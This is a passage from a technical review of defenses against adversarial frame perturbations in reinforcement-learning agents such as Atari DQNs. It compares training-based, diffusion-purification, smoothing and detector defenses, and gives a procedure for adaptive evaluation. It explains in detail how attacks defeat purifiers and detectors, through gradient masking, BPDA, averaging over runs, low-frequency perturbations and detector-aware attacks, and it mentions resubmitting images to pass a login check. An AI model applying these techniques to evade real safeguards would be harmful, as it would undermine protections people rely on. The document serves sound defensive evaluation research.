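The most successful version of BCL in Pong trains on perturbed frames instead of interval bounds. It computes each perturbation with a single gradient step from a random starting point and stores it for reuse. This avoids loose bounds, but training on examples gives no guarantee against perturbations that the attack fails to find.

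Choosing among several runs was essential. When Wu and Vorobeychik raised the budget in the same way but trained only once at each level, the agent scored −21 in Pong at 20/255, compared with 21 when they used several runs.

The table compares these agents with those in Sun and Zheng's experiments. BCL-RADIAL is the version of BCL that trains with interval bounds. DP-DQN's scores were measured under PGD attacks, and each of the other scores is the agent's lowest across Wu and Vorobeychik's four attacks.

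| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong under attack | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCL-MOS | 21.0 | 20.9 (at 25/255) | 34.0 | 25.9 |
| BCL-RADIAL | 21.0 | −21.0 (at 25/255) | 33.1 | 25.9 |
| DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.7 (at 15/255) | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 18.3 (at 15/255) | 31.2 | 30.7 |

In Pong, BCL-MOS does at least as well as purification at a larger budget. In Freeway, it scores 3 to 5 points less under attack and 3 to 5 points more without one. In BankHeist, another Atari game, its best version scored 961.5 at 15/255, while the earlier training-based methods scored 0. These comparisons across papers are approximate. Wu and Vorobeychik didn't test PA-AD, which was the strongest attack on several of Sun and Zheng's agents.

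The same method can also score very differently in two papers. In Freeway at 15/255, SA-DQN scored 0 in Sun and Zheng's tests and 19.3 in Wu and Vorobeychik's. Wu and Vorobeychik used a version that computes tighter bounds, which may explain the difference. Their agent also scored nearly the same at 10/255 and 20/255, so its actions may also have barely depended on the screen.

BCL's weakness is the amount of training it needs. Wu and Vorobeychik gave every method 4.5 million frames per run, but BCL needs many runs. Without skipping, it averaged 66 runs in Pong (about 297 million frames), which matches three runs at each budget from 4/255 to 25/255. BCL-MOS averaged 19.3 runs (about 87 million frames). A plain DQN took about 3 hours per million frames on Sun and Zheng's machine, and at that speed 87 million frames would take almost 11 days.

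Wu and Vorobeychik found that training PPO-based agents on two games was stable enough to need only one run per budget. A run of 25 million steps took 10 hours for one game and 34 for the other on an RTX 2080 Ti.

### Speed during play

Sun and Zheng measured speed over five test episodes. The last column converts their figures from frames per second to milliseconds per frame.

| Environment | Method | Frames per second | Milliseconds per frame |
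|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 502 | 2.0 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 635 | 1.6 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-O | 6.6 | 152 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-F | 93 | 11 |
| Gridworld | SA-DQN | 607 | 1.6 |
| Gridworld | WocaR-DQN | 721 | 1.4 |
| Gridworld | BP-DQN | 192 | 5.2 |

SA-DQN and WocaR run the same type of network during play, so the difference of about 25% in their running times in Pong must come from the code or the measurement. Differences of this size are therefore weak evidence that one defense is slower than another. DP-DQN-F takes more than five times as long per frame as SA-DQN, although Sun and Zheng describe their speeds as comparable. In the gridworld, BP-DQN, the belief-tracking agent, takes about three to four times as long as the training-based agents.

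Whether these delays matter depends on how often the agent has to act. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and an agent usually chooses one action for every four frames, so it has about 67 milliseconds per decision. If each frame in the table corresponds to one decision, the training-based agents need about 3% of this time, DP-DQN-F needs about 16%, and DP-DQN-O needs more than twice the time available.

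DP-DQN-O takes 10 reverse diffusion steps at the smaller budgets and 30 at 15/255, and its published speed could refer to either setting. If it refers to 30 steps, the agent would need about 50 milliseconds for 10 steps and could meet the deadline at the smaller budgets, but RADIAL already does better there with a fraction of the computation. At 15/255, where purification is most useful, DP-DQN-O misses the deadline whichever setting the published speed refers to.

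DP-DQN-F takes one to four steps. Even if its 11 milliseconds covered only one step, four steps would take at most 43 milliseconds. The conclusion would also hold if Sun and Zheng had counted every frame of the game instead of every decision, in which case DP-DQN-F would need 43 milliseconds per decision and DP-DQN-O about 600. DP-DQN-F might be too slow only if the 11 milliseconds covered a single step and Sun and Zheng had also counted every frame.

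DP-DQN-O's returns don't reflect the time it takes to choose an action, because the Atari simulator pauses until the agent has chosen. In a game that kept running, the action would arrive about nine frames late, and the ball might already have passed the paddle. A robot that acts every 20 milliseconds could use DP-DQN-F on similar hardware, but with less time to spare.

### Faster samplers

Distillation makes purification about 14 times as fast but makes returns in Pong somewhat less stable. Newer samplers can also reduce the number of steps. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* uses the EDM formulation, which needs fewer reverse steps than the DDPM in DP-DQN-O. The paper uses its diffusion model in an attack, and the sampler makes the model fast enough to alter frames in real time. A defender could use the same sampler to clean perturbed frames.

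*Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends consistency models, which learn to turn noise into a finished sample in one or a few steps. The survey covers diffusion models that choose a robot's actions, and it favors consistency models partly because they are deterministic, so a robot on an assembly line repeats the same motion each time. Determinism would be a drawback for DP-DQN, because its pessimistic rule needs cleaned images that differ from one another.

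Latency remains a concern in current work on robots. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) considers adding diffusion steps to a robot's policy to widen its choice of actions, but rejects this because of the extra computation and delay. A purifier's steps add to the time the policy already takes.

### Training time

In their abstract, Sun and Zheng describe the training overhead of their approach as comparable to that of regularization-based methods. This description is fair for Pong but not for the gridworld.

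| Environment | Method | Belief or diffusion model | Ordinary DQN | Robust training | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | | | | 38 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | | | | 50 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-O | 1.5 | 18 | 30 | 49.5 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-F | 1 | 18 | 24 | 43 |
| Gridworld | SA-DQN | | | | 3 |
| Gridworld | WocaR-DQN | | | | 3.5 |
| Gridworld | BP-DQN | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7 | 9.1 |

In the gridworld, BP-DQN takes about three times as long to train as SA-DQN. Sun and Zheng acknowledge this in the appendix and point to BP-DQN's much higher returns.

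In Pong, the total training times are similar only because DP-DQN's robust training lasts just one million frames. This stage takes 30 hours with the full diffusion model, while SA-DQN takes about 6 hours per million frames and WocaR about 8. DP-DQN is slower because for every frame it simulates a ten-step PGD attack, cleans the perturbed frame, and cleans the true states before and after the action. If a harder game required six million frames of robust training, this stage alone would take 180 hours.

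On the other hand, a single DP-DQN policy trained at 1/255 covered all three budgets, whereas training three separate SA-DQN policies would take 114 hours. A designer who already has a trained DQN can also skip the 18 hours in the middle column. Skipping robust training saves the most time. In Pong, an ordinary DQN with a diffusion model in front of it does almost as well as the complete method. Adding that model to an existing agent takes about an hour and a half of training, but each frame still takes longer to process during play.

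Training with BCL takes weeks of computation at worst, but the finished policy runs as fast as a plain DQN on any number of machines. A purifier is quick to train, but every copy of the agent needs hardware fast enough to run it in time.

### Which defenses come with guarantees

All the returns above were measured under particular attacks, and a stronger attack might lower them. A certificate gives a bound that holds for every perturbation within a given budget. Interval bounds can certify single decisions. If the lowest possible Q-value of the best action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action, no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's choice. The test is inconclusive in states where the intervals overlap, which they nearly always do at large budgets.

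Randomized smoothing also works with large networks. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and combines the results. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the combined result much. CROP (Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies this to DQNs by averaging the Q-values of the copies. Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound on the return of a whole episode. It needed a new proof because the standard one for classifiers assumes a fixed input, while an agent's later observations depend on its earlier actions.

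Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that both methods greatly reduce performance because the policy wasn't trained with the added noise. They also identified a weakness in CROP's certificates, which depend on the range of Q-values the network can output. In one of their examples, the certified perturbation is 0.007 if that range is −10 to 10 but 0.086 if it is −3.5 to 3.5. CROP estimates the range from sampled episodes, so if the true range is wider than the estimate, the certified perturbation can be much too large.

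Their own method for DQNs, S-DQN, lets the noisy copies vote for an action, which makes the range of Q-values irrelevant. Let p₁ be the share of votes for the winning action, p₂ the share for the runner-up, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. No perturbation smaller than

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change the winner. In practice the agent estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

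R is a Euclidean distance, so it can't be compared directly with the budgets in the Atari tables. If σ is 0.1, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the votes split 90% to 10%, R is 0.128. An attacker who changes all 7,056 pixels of a frame by one grey level moves the frame by 84/255, or 0.33, which is well outside the certificate. If every pixel changes by 15/255, the distance is 4.9. The certificate covers a change of 33 grey levels to a single pixel, but only about 0.4 levels if the attacker changes every pixel.

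The bound for a whole episode is harder to satisfy because the perturbations add up. An attacker who can move each observation by a distance ε has a total budget of B = ε√H over H steps. The theorem guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the Φ(−B/σ) percentile of the return without an attack, with noise present in both cases. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by 3% of one grey level. Then B is 0.32 and the percentile is about 0.08%, so the median return under attack is guaranteed to be no worse than roughly the worst of 1,250 unattacked episodes.

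Neither version of DP-DQN has a certificate of this kind. Sun and Zheng's theorem covers a tabular algorithm without a diffusion model. The bounds by Luu and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues depend on the denoiser's largest error over all perturbations, which nobody can measure for a diffusion model. A smoothed agent could use a diffusion model as its denoiser, but it would have to clean many noisy copies of each frame instead of four. With 100 copies, DP-DQN-F's 11 milliseconds could become about 270 if the time grew in proportion to the number of copies.

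*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) considers agents whose goal accounts for the risk of bad outcomes as well as the average return. A lower bound on this goal would be more useful for a vehicle or a robot than a bound on average return alone, because the average can be good even when rare disasters occur.

### Defenses that combine the two approaches

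S-DQN puts a trained denoiser in front of an existing Q-network, which makes it partly a purification method. The denoiser needs only one forward pass per noisy copy. Its training minimizes both the difference between the denoised frame and the true one and the error in the Q-values computed from the denoised frame. Including the Q-value error discourages the denoiser from erasing small but important objects, such as the ball in Pong, because erasing them would make the Q-values wrong.

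Sun, Gao and Weng tested S-DQN with the denoiser feeding either an ordinary DQN or a RADIAL policy. The scores are averaged over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner and scaled so that an ordinary DQN scores 1 without an attack and 0 under attack. Attack budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 are about 3, 8 and 13 grey levels.

| Agent | No attack | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.05 | PA-AD, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
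| RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| RADIAL with smoothing but no denoiser | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| S-DQN with a plain DQN | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| S-DQN with RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

A denoiser combined with a RADIAL policy is far more robust at the largest budget than either part alone, and its clean return is the same as RADIAL's. The denoiser likely removes most of the perturbation, and the trained policy tolerates what is left. The attacks on the smoothed agents accounted for the added noise and the denoiser, so this evaluation was more demanding than DP-DQN's. The gain from combining the two defenses suggests also trying a smoothness-trained policy behind a diffusion model, where Sun and Zheng's ablation used only a plain DQN.

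Recurrent policies trained against an attacker also belong to both families, because they change how the agent trains but also use its history during play, without a separate model of the true state. Schott and colleagues explain that such a policy is less sensitive to a perturbation of any single frame because it acts on a whole sequence. Unlike random noise, a learned attacker can learn that a constant offset works and force the policy to cope with it.

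Defenses based on alternating training need little computation at run time but a lot during training. Sun and Zheng call alternating training computationally prohibitive for large environments such as Atari games. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), the attacker in ATLA has difficulty with inputs of that size, while PA-AD can handle them. The paper proposes a "virtual" form of alternating training for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

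Alternating training doesn't always produce the most robust policy, even for small inputs. Sun, Gao and Weng trained each agent 15 times on two simulated walking robots and reported the median. Under the most damaging of four attacks, an ATLA agent scored 0.18 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary agent and 0.34 for WocaR. Training the ATLA agent with smoothing raised its score to 0.45.

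GRAD and PROTECTED treat the agent and the attacker as players in a game. GRAD, by Liang and colleagues, considers attackers whose successive perturbations are related. It repeatedly trains a new agent against the attackers found so far, and a new attacker against the agents, which builds a collection of strategies for each side. The final agent must therefore handle many attackers instead of only the latest one.

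PROTECTED prepares several policies before deployment, chosen so that none is worse than another against every attacker. During deployment, it shifts toward the policies with the best observed returns. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes both methods as potentially more robust than smoothness penalties but says they require too much computation for image inputs.

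The Freeway results show why switching between policies could help. RADIAL scores 33.4 without an attack and 21.6 under PA-AD at 15/255, while DP-DQN-F scores 31.2 and 28.9. Suppose an agent tried each policy for five episodes and then kept the better one. Compared with using the better policy from the start, it would lose 11 points in total without an attack and about 37 under the attack. Over 100 episodes, both losses are below half a point per episode. If there were no attack, the agent could also stop running the diffusion model after the trial. Sun and Zheng suggest adapting a policy to the actual attack with samples collected during use, since they doubt that one fixed policy can be best against every attack.

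Such an agent has to observe its reward during use and survive its mistakes. Taking five bad episodes to detect an attack is acceptable for a game-playing program but not for a car. An attacker could also wait to attack until the trial episodes were over and the agent had settled on RADIAL. The agent would then have to keep comparing its policies throughout its use, and would lose some return each time the attacker changed tactics.

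## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who waits for the trial episodes to end uses knowledge of the defense. An adaptive attack goes further and accounts for the whole defense, including any denoiser or detector. Most published scores for purifiers and detectors come from attacks on the policy alone. A high score under such an attack may mean that the defense removed the weakness, or only that it kept that attack from finding it.

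### How an attack can fail while the weakness remains

Suppose a denoiser rounds every reading to the nearest whole number. It turns 0.49 into 0 and 0.51 into 1, so a change of 0.02 in the reading can change the policy's input by 1. PGD would not find this change. It follows the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. The gradient of a rounded value is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist, so an attack that starts at 0.49 has no direction to move in. Researchers call this gradient masking because the defense hides the gradient without removing the weakness.

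A common remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real denoiser to get its output but computes the gradient as if the denoiser returned its input unchanged. In the example this gives a gradient of 1, so an attacker who wants a higher output raises the reading until it passes 0.5. The approximation works here because raising a reading can never lower its rounded value.

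BPDA works much less well on diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression largely preserve the image, so treating them as if they did nothing is a reasonable approximation. Diffusion models make larger, structured changes, so BPDA's gradient no longer matches what the purifier does.

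The exact gradient of a diffusion model exists, but the standard way of computing it keeps the intermediate results of every reverse step in memory. Evaluators have worked around this in several ways. The adjoint method solves a second equation backward in time, and its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so the calculation fits in memory. Checkpointing stores the image after each step and recomputes the other intermediate results, which gives the exact gradient if the code is correct.

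A diffusion model draws fresh noise on every run, so a perturbation that defeats one run may fail on the next. To counter this, attackers usually average the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging 20 independent runs reduces the random error in the gradient to about 22% of its single-run size.

Averaging gradients over runs can also hide a weakness. Suppose that raising a pixel fools the policy in half the runs and lowering it fools the policy in the other half. The average gradient is zero, so the attacker changes nothing and fails, although either change would succeed half the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove in *DiffHammer* (2024) that averaging can fail in this way whenever two groups of runs have sufficiently different weaknesses. Their attack looks for the largest group of runs that share a weakness and targets that group.

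### An evaluation procedure

An evaluator can guard against these errors by working in the following order:

1. State what the attacker knows. A demanding test reveals the policy, the denoiser or detector, and all their settings, but not the random numbers the agent will draw. A second test can reveal those too, to measure how much of the robustness depends on them.
2. Include the whole defense in the attack's objective. Against a purifier, the attack should target the action the agent takes after cleaning. Against a detector, it should also try to avoid an alarm. If the agent has a memory, the objective has to cover the effect of each observation on later steps.
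3. Average over the defense's randomness, and increase the number of samples until the result stops changing.
4. Check the gradients against small numerical changes to the input. If they are unreliable, use an attack that needs no gradients, or an attacker that learns from the agent's return.
5. Raise the budget until the defense fails.
6. Repeat the attack from different starting points, on different episodes and on separately trained agents. Report the lowest average return that any of the attacks achieved.

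The fifth step also tests the attack. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 15/255, so the agent's return under an optimal attack cannot rise with the budget. If the attacker can change every pixel by any amount, it can show the agent a blank screen all the time. An agent without a memory then plays no better than one that ignores its observations, and scores at most about 21 in Freeway. If the measured return stays above that level, the attack is faulty.

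Some of Sun and Zheng's results look doubtful by this standard. Under MinBest in the gridworld, a plain DQN scored 98.2 with a standard deviation of 137 at both budgets, although one budget was five times the other. In Pong, the faster version of DP-DQN scored 20.6, 20.4 and then a perfect 21.0 under MinBest as the budget rose from 1/255 to 15/255. The cleaner's settings also changed with the budget, so each score comes from a differently configured agent, but the attack barely lowered the score at any budget. No test went beyond 15/255, so the budget at which DP-DQN fails is unknown.

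### The record in image classification

Diffusion purification has a longer record of adaptive testing in image classification. The standard dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of attacked photographs that the classifier still labels correctly. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced DiffPure claimed a robust accuracy of 70.64% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a budget of 8/255.

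Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, repeated the test at the same budget on 512 photographs. They ran PGD for 200 updates, averaging over 20 purifications. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with gradients from the adjoint method, but 46.84% with gradients from a surrogate process. Accuracy also depended on the attack. It was 63.60% under AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim note may not suit randomized defenses.

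Other defenses lost even more accuracy. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that uses the attacked image as a guide during denoising, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD with surrogate gradients. DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero. SODEF appeared to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method, but with full gradients the defended classifier scored 49.28%, lower than without the defense.

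Lee and Kim recommend using PGD with averaging rather than AutoAttack, and computing gradients directly through the whole defense where memory allows. *ADBM* (2024) followed similar principles and found a robust accuracy of 45.83% for DiffPure with 100 reverse steps. Cutting the reverse process to 10 steps lowered this only to 41.02%, so most of the remaining robustness did not depend on a long chain of steps.

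*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers as well as the model. It concludes that purifiers evade attacks mainly through randomness and have little ability to remove the perturbation itself. The more recent *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reaches the partly similar conclusion that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often weaken a perturbation by smoothing it.

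The next dispute concerned how to count success against a random defense. Earlier tests purified each finished attack image once. But someone trying to get past a login check can submit the same image again and needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted a defense as robust on an image only if it survived all ten of ten purifications. At 8/255, 46.3% of images were ones on which DiffPure sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded, and testing once overstated its robustness to ten attempts by 17.9 percentage points. (The paper prints 41.7% for one test and 59.6% for ten. These figures are either swapped or are the attacker's success rates, since more attempts can't make a defense more robust.)

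At 4/255, their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 66.62% on an average run, compared with 69.80% under PGD. The share of images classified correctly in all ten runs was 35.16%. The attack accounts for only part of that lower figure, because the purifier's own randomness also causes errors. Even without an attack, accuracy was 90.98% on an average run, but only 76.56% of images were classified correctly in all ten.

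In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) agree that a single purification is an inadequate test but dispute the rest of this diagnosis. They attribute much of the apparent robustness to faulty gradients. Some earlier code averaged too few runs, and some computed the backward pass at slightly different time steps from the forward pass because of rounding. For guided purifiers such as GDMP, earlier code also ignored the path by which the attacked image influences each reverse step. Kassis and colleagues also found gradient errors in the DiffHammer code. After they corrected these errors, standard attacks worked better than those adapted to diffusion, and robustness over repeated purifications fell below 17.19%.

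They also prove that an attack through the whole purifier in effect targets the diffusion model, steering it toward images that the classifier mislabels. This undermines the argument that the output must look natural because the model learned from natural images. The theorem describes what the attack optimizes but not how often it succeeds, so the case against purification still rests on the experiments.

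Classifying several purified copies of an image and taking a vote restored some robustness against attacks with a fixed limit on pixel changes. Kassis and colleagues defeated the vote with low-frequency perturbations, which change neighboring pixels together, and report robustness of about zero on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. These perturbations have to keep the image looking similar but don't have to stay within that pixel limit, so this result isn't directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84%.

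*TARO* (2026) confirms that the low-frequency attack reduces two standard purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and reports that its own purifier remains substantially more robust. Its test averaged over 20 purifications, while Kassis and colleagues used up to 128, so a stronger test of the new purifier is possible. The table gives the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Limit on the change | Robust accuracy |
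|---|---|---|
| Original paper, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 8/255 per pixel | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | 8/255 per pixel | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with averaging and surrogate gradients | 8/255 per pixel | 46.84% |
| Wang and colleagues, average run | 4/255 per pixel | 66.62% |
| Wang and colleagues, all ten runs | 4/255 per pixel | 35.16% |
| *TARO*, low-frequency attack on DiffPure with a newer sampler | Visual similarity | 0.0% |

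### What carries over to sequential control

The gradient errors carry over to reinforcement learning because they occur in the purifier, not in the classifier behind it. They should be easier to avoid in games. DP-DQN-F takes only one to four reverse steps on small frames, so an evaluator or an attacker can probably compute exact gradients through the whole purifier without running out of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) found on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, that purifiers with a short diffusion were vulnerable, partly because their gradients are easy to compute. A moderate length gave the best robust accuracy, since a long diffusion damaged the images.

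An attacker has to resubmit a photograph to get a new random draw, but a control agent draws new noise at every step. If a perturbation has an independent 5% chance of succeeding against purification at each step, an attacker who perturbs 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of causing at least one wrong action. Most single mistakes in Pong do no harm, so the average return is a reasonable measure there. For a vehicle, the evaluator should also report how often an episode ends in disaster.

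The accuracy figures don't carry over to Pong, where cleaning is easier because the attacker can't erase the ball from the observation. The attacker might still find a perturbation that makes the diffusion model erase or move the ball. The returns in Sun and Zheng's tables can't rule this out unless the attack searched for such a perturbation.

An evaluator can also take more time than a real attacker. Lee and Kim's test requires 4,000 purifications per photograph. At DP-DQN-F's published speed of about 11 milliseconds for four cleaned images, this would take 11 seconds per frame, or about three hours for an episode of 1,000 decisions, not counting the gradients. A simulator can pause for this, but a live attacker has about 67 milliseconds per decision and would need a faster method, such as a learned attack that does most of its computation in advance.

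Learned attackers also help the evaluator. An attacker trained against the complete agent needs only the return, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. Choosing among whole images is hard for it, but attacks such as SHIFT, which change what the scene shows, make the choice easier by searching only among plausible scenes.

### Which published tests included the defense

The table lists whether the attacks in the main reinforcement-learning experiments took the denoiser, tracker or detector into account.

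| Work | Defense | Inside the attack? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Zheng | DP-DQN (diffusion) | Not in training; unstated for testing | No clear test of the cleaner |
| Sun and Zheng | BP-DQN (belief tracking) | Not in training; unstated for testing | No attacker that steers the belief |
| Yang and Xu | DMBP (state from history) | Yes, for the current step | Only 20 random candidates; ignores later steps |
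| Lin, Liu and colleagues | Frame-prediction detector | No | Attack targets the policy alone |
| Xiong and colleagues | Detector and denoiser | Not in the action and Q-value attacks | Value of the learned attack depends on its training |
| Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen | Curvature detector | Yes | No fallback; steps attacked separately |
| Luu and colleagues | Rounding, clustering, autoencoders | Yes, in the "aware" tests | Some transformations mask gradients |
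| Sun, Gao and Weng | S-DQN (noise and denoiser) | Yes | Other adaptive attacks may be stronger |
| Li and colleagues | CaDiff | No attacker | Gaussian noise only |
| Mittag and colleagues | Transition detector | No attacker | Faults and changed dynamics only |

DP-DQN deserves the closest look because its scores at 15/255 are the main evidence for purification in games. In Sun and Zheng's training pseudocode, PGD lowers the Q-value of the Q-network's greedy action on the perturbed frame. The agent runs the diffusion model and applies the pessimistic rule only after this attack finishes, so the attack includes neither. In their tabular algorithm, by contrast, the simulated attacker responds to the pessimistic policy.

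For testing, Sun and Zheng define PGD by the same formula as in training and again use ten steps. They define MinBest using action probabilities computed from Q-values. These formulas are consistent with an attack on only the Q-network, but the paper doesn't specify whether the policy in them includes the cleaner, which could be determined only from the test code.

The results in Freeway at 3/255 also suggest that the perturbations may have been designed for the bare network, without the cleaning step. Replacing PGD with PA-AD greatly lowers the scores of SA-DQN and WocaR but slightly raises that of DP-DQN-F. Cleaning would remove the effect of a perturbation designed for the bare network, whichever attack produced it. However, a very effective cleaner could produce the same scores, so they are only a reason for suspicion.

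PA-AD is harder to classify because its director might train against the complete agent while its actor computes the perturbation without accounting for the diffusion model. The diffusion model would then remove whatever the actor produced, and the director would learn only that no direction works. A full test has to include the diffusion model in both the director's training and the actor's computation. Sun and Zheng don't say whether their test did.

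Such a test would take a moderate amount of time with DP-DQN-F, the faster version. At the published speeds, it needs about three hours to play a million frames, while DP-DQN-O would need about 42 hours. The attacker's computation would add to both times.

Until someone runs this test, the low scores in the comparison with training-based defenses are stronger evidence than the high ones. A policy's return under any one attack is only an upper limit on its return under the best attack. SA-DQN's average of −20 in Pong under PA-AD at 15/255 is therefore firm evidence that it can fail at that budget, but DP-DQN-O's 19.3 could be far above what it would score against an attacker who knows the defense.

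DMBP has the opposite problem, because Yang and Xu's attack includes the denoiser but tries only 20 random perturbations per step. If damage grows in proportion to each coordinate's change, and all 17 coordinates of a simulated robot's state matter equally, the best of 20 uniformly random perturbations does about 26% as much damage on average as the optimal one. Their attack with a budget of 0.10 is therefore about as strong as an optimal attack with a budget of 0.026.

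In the tests by Lin, Liu and colleagues, the attacker optimized its perturbations against the policy but not the frame predictor. An adaptive attacker would look for perturbations that mislead both networks, so that the observed and predicted frames lead to the same wrong action and the defense does not detect the attack.

Xiong and colleagues' learned attacker could, in principle, learn to evade both the detector and the denoiser, but only if it trained against the defended agent instead of the original policy. If the defended agent earns a high return against an attacker trained on the original policy, this shows only that the attacker's perturbations don't transfer to the defended agent.

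Luu and colleagues tested each transformation against attackers who knew about it and attackers who didn't. On Walker2d, the return with rounding was about a third lower when the attacker knew about it, so the attack at least partly overcame the rounding. The return with vector quantization barely changed. This could be real robustness, or the attack could have approximated the gradient poorly, since the gradient of vector quantization is zero almost everywhere. A gradient-free attack would help distinguish the two.

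### The adaptive test of curvature detection

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their curvature detector with two adaptive attacks. They followed a 2020 method from Tramèr and colleagues, who advise keeping the attack simple while choosing an objective that closely matches defeating the whole defense.

In the first attack, feature matching, the attacker tries to perturb a frame so that the network's outputs match those for a normal frame that calls for a different action. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen ran up to 1,000 PGD iterations and tried a wide range of step sizes. With false alarms on 1% of normal frames, the older odds test detected less than 2% of the perturbed frames in each of six games, while the curvature test still detected 86% to 99%.

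The second attack adds the detector's statistic L to the quantity that the Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes. L depends on the sign of a gradient, and the sign, like a rounded value, is flat except where it jumps, so the attack uses BPDA. A version without the sign is fully differentiable but performed significantly worse.

They searched over the attack's settings, using up to 30,000 iterations, and found that perturbations that were harder to detect were also less likely to change the agent's action. They therefore chose the least detectable settings that reduced the attack's impact by at most 10%. For the simpler random-noise test, they averaged the attack's objective over 50 noise samples. The table shows the share of attacked frames that each test detected at a 1% false-alarm rate, under the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack and under the adaptive version.

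| Game | Curvature, ordinary | Curvature, adaptive | Random noise, ordinary | Random noise, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 0.910 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.346 |
| RoadRunner | 0.988 | 0.849 | 0.594 | 0.348 |
| Alien | 0.945 | 0.445 | 0.642 | 0.351 |
| Seaquest | 0.723 | 0.381 | 0.516 | 0.193 |
| Boxing | 0.856 | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.621 |
| Pong | 0.850 | 0.712 | 0.494 | 0.325 |
| Robotank | 0.713 | 0.657 | 0.119 | 0.097 |

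Across the games, the curvature test's average detection rate fell from 86% to 63%, so it missed about two and a half times as many attacked frames. Testing against one adaptive attack isn't enough. On Seaquest, the detector caught 95.5% of frames under feature matching but only 38.1% under the attack that targeted L.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen conclude that the detector remains effective because an attacker has to give up some impact to avoid it. The results support this trade-off, but the 10% limit shows only one point on it. An attacker willing to lose 20% of its impact might be much harder to detect. A curve of detection rate against impact would show how much impact an attacker must give up to evade detection.

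The test also doesn't measure return with a fallback in place. In the earlier example, 10 of an episode's 1,000 steps are attacked, and each attacked step loses 10 points. With the Seaquest detection rate of 72.3%, the detector improves the return in that example if the fallback loses less than about 4.2 points per step. At 38.1%, the fallback has to lose less than 2.8 points per step.

This calculation assumes that the attacker perturbs a fixed set of steps even when this raises alarms. An attacker that knows how the detector works can compute L and leave a frame unchanged whenever the perturbation would raise an alarm. The attack then causes no alarms, but the perturbations that pass still reach the policy. An evaluation should therefore measure the agent's return over the whole episode against an attacker that chooses when to act.

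### Weak attacks on training-based defenses

SA-DQN, WocaR and RADIAL are easier to test because each defense is a single network, with no random cleaner or long chain of reverse steps. An attacker can therefore get its exact gradient with little computation. Published scores can still be too high. In Freeway, SA-DQN and WocaR score much lower under PA-AD than under PGD, which shows that exact gradients don't make PGD a strong attack. PGD optimizes the perturbation for one step at a time and can get stuck at one that is only locally the worst.

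The training can also make PGD less effective without making the policy equally robust. A smoothness penalty discourages the Q-values from changing near the true state, so an attack that starts there may have only a weak gradient to follow. Starting the attack from many random points helps. Wu and Vorobeychik did this and reported a much lower score for RADIAL in Freeway at 15/255 than Sun and Zheng did. The two papers may differ in other details, but the lower score shows that the higher one is not a safe estimate of RADIAL's worst case.

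An evaluator can also test the hardened agent with perturbations computed on a different network, such as an ordinary DQN for the same game. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen cite earlier work by Korkmaz showing that adversarially trained policies learn similar non-robust features, which allow attacks without access to the policy's internals. If the transferred perturbations do more damage than perturbations computed on the agent itself, the direct attack is failing, and the agent's score under it should not count as evidence of robustness.

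## Attacks that change what the scene shows

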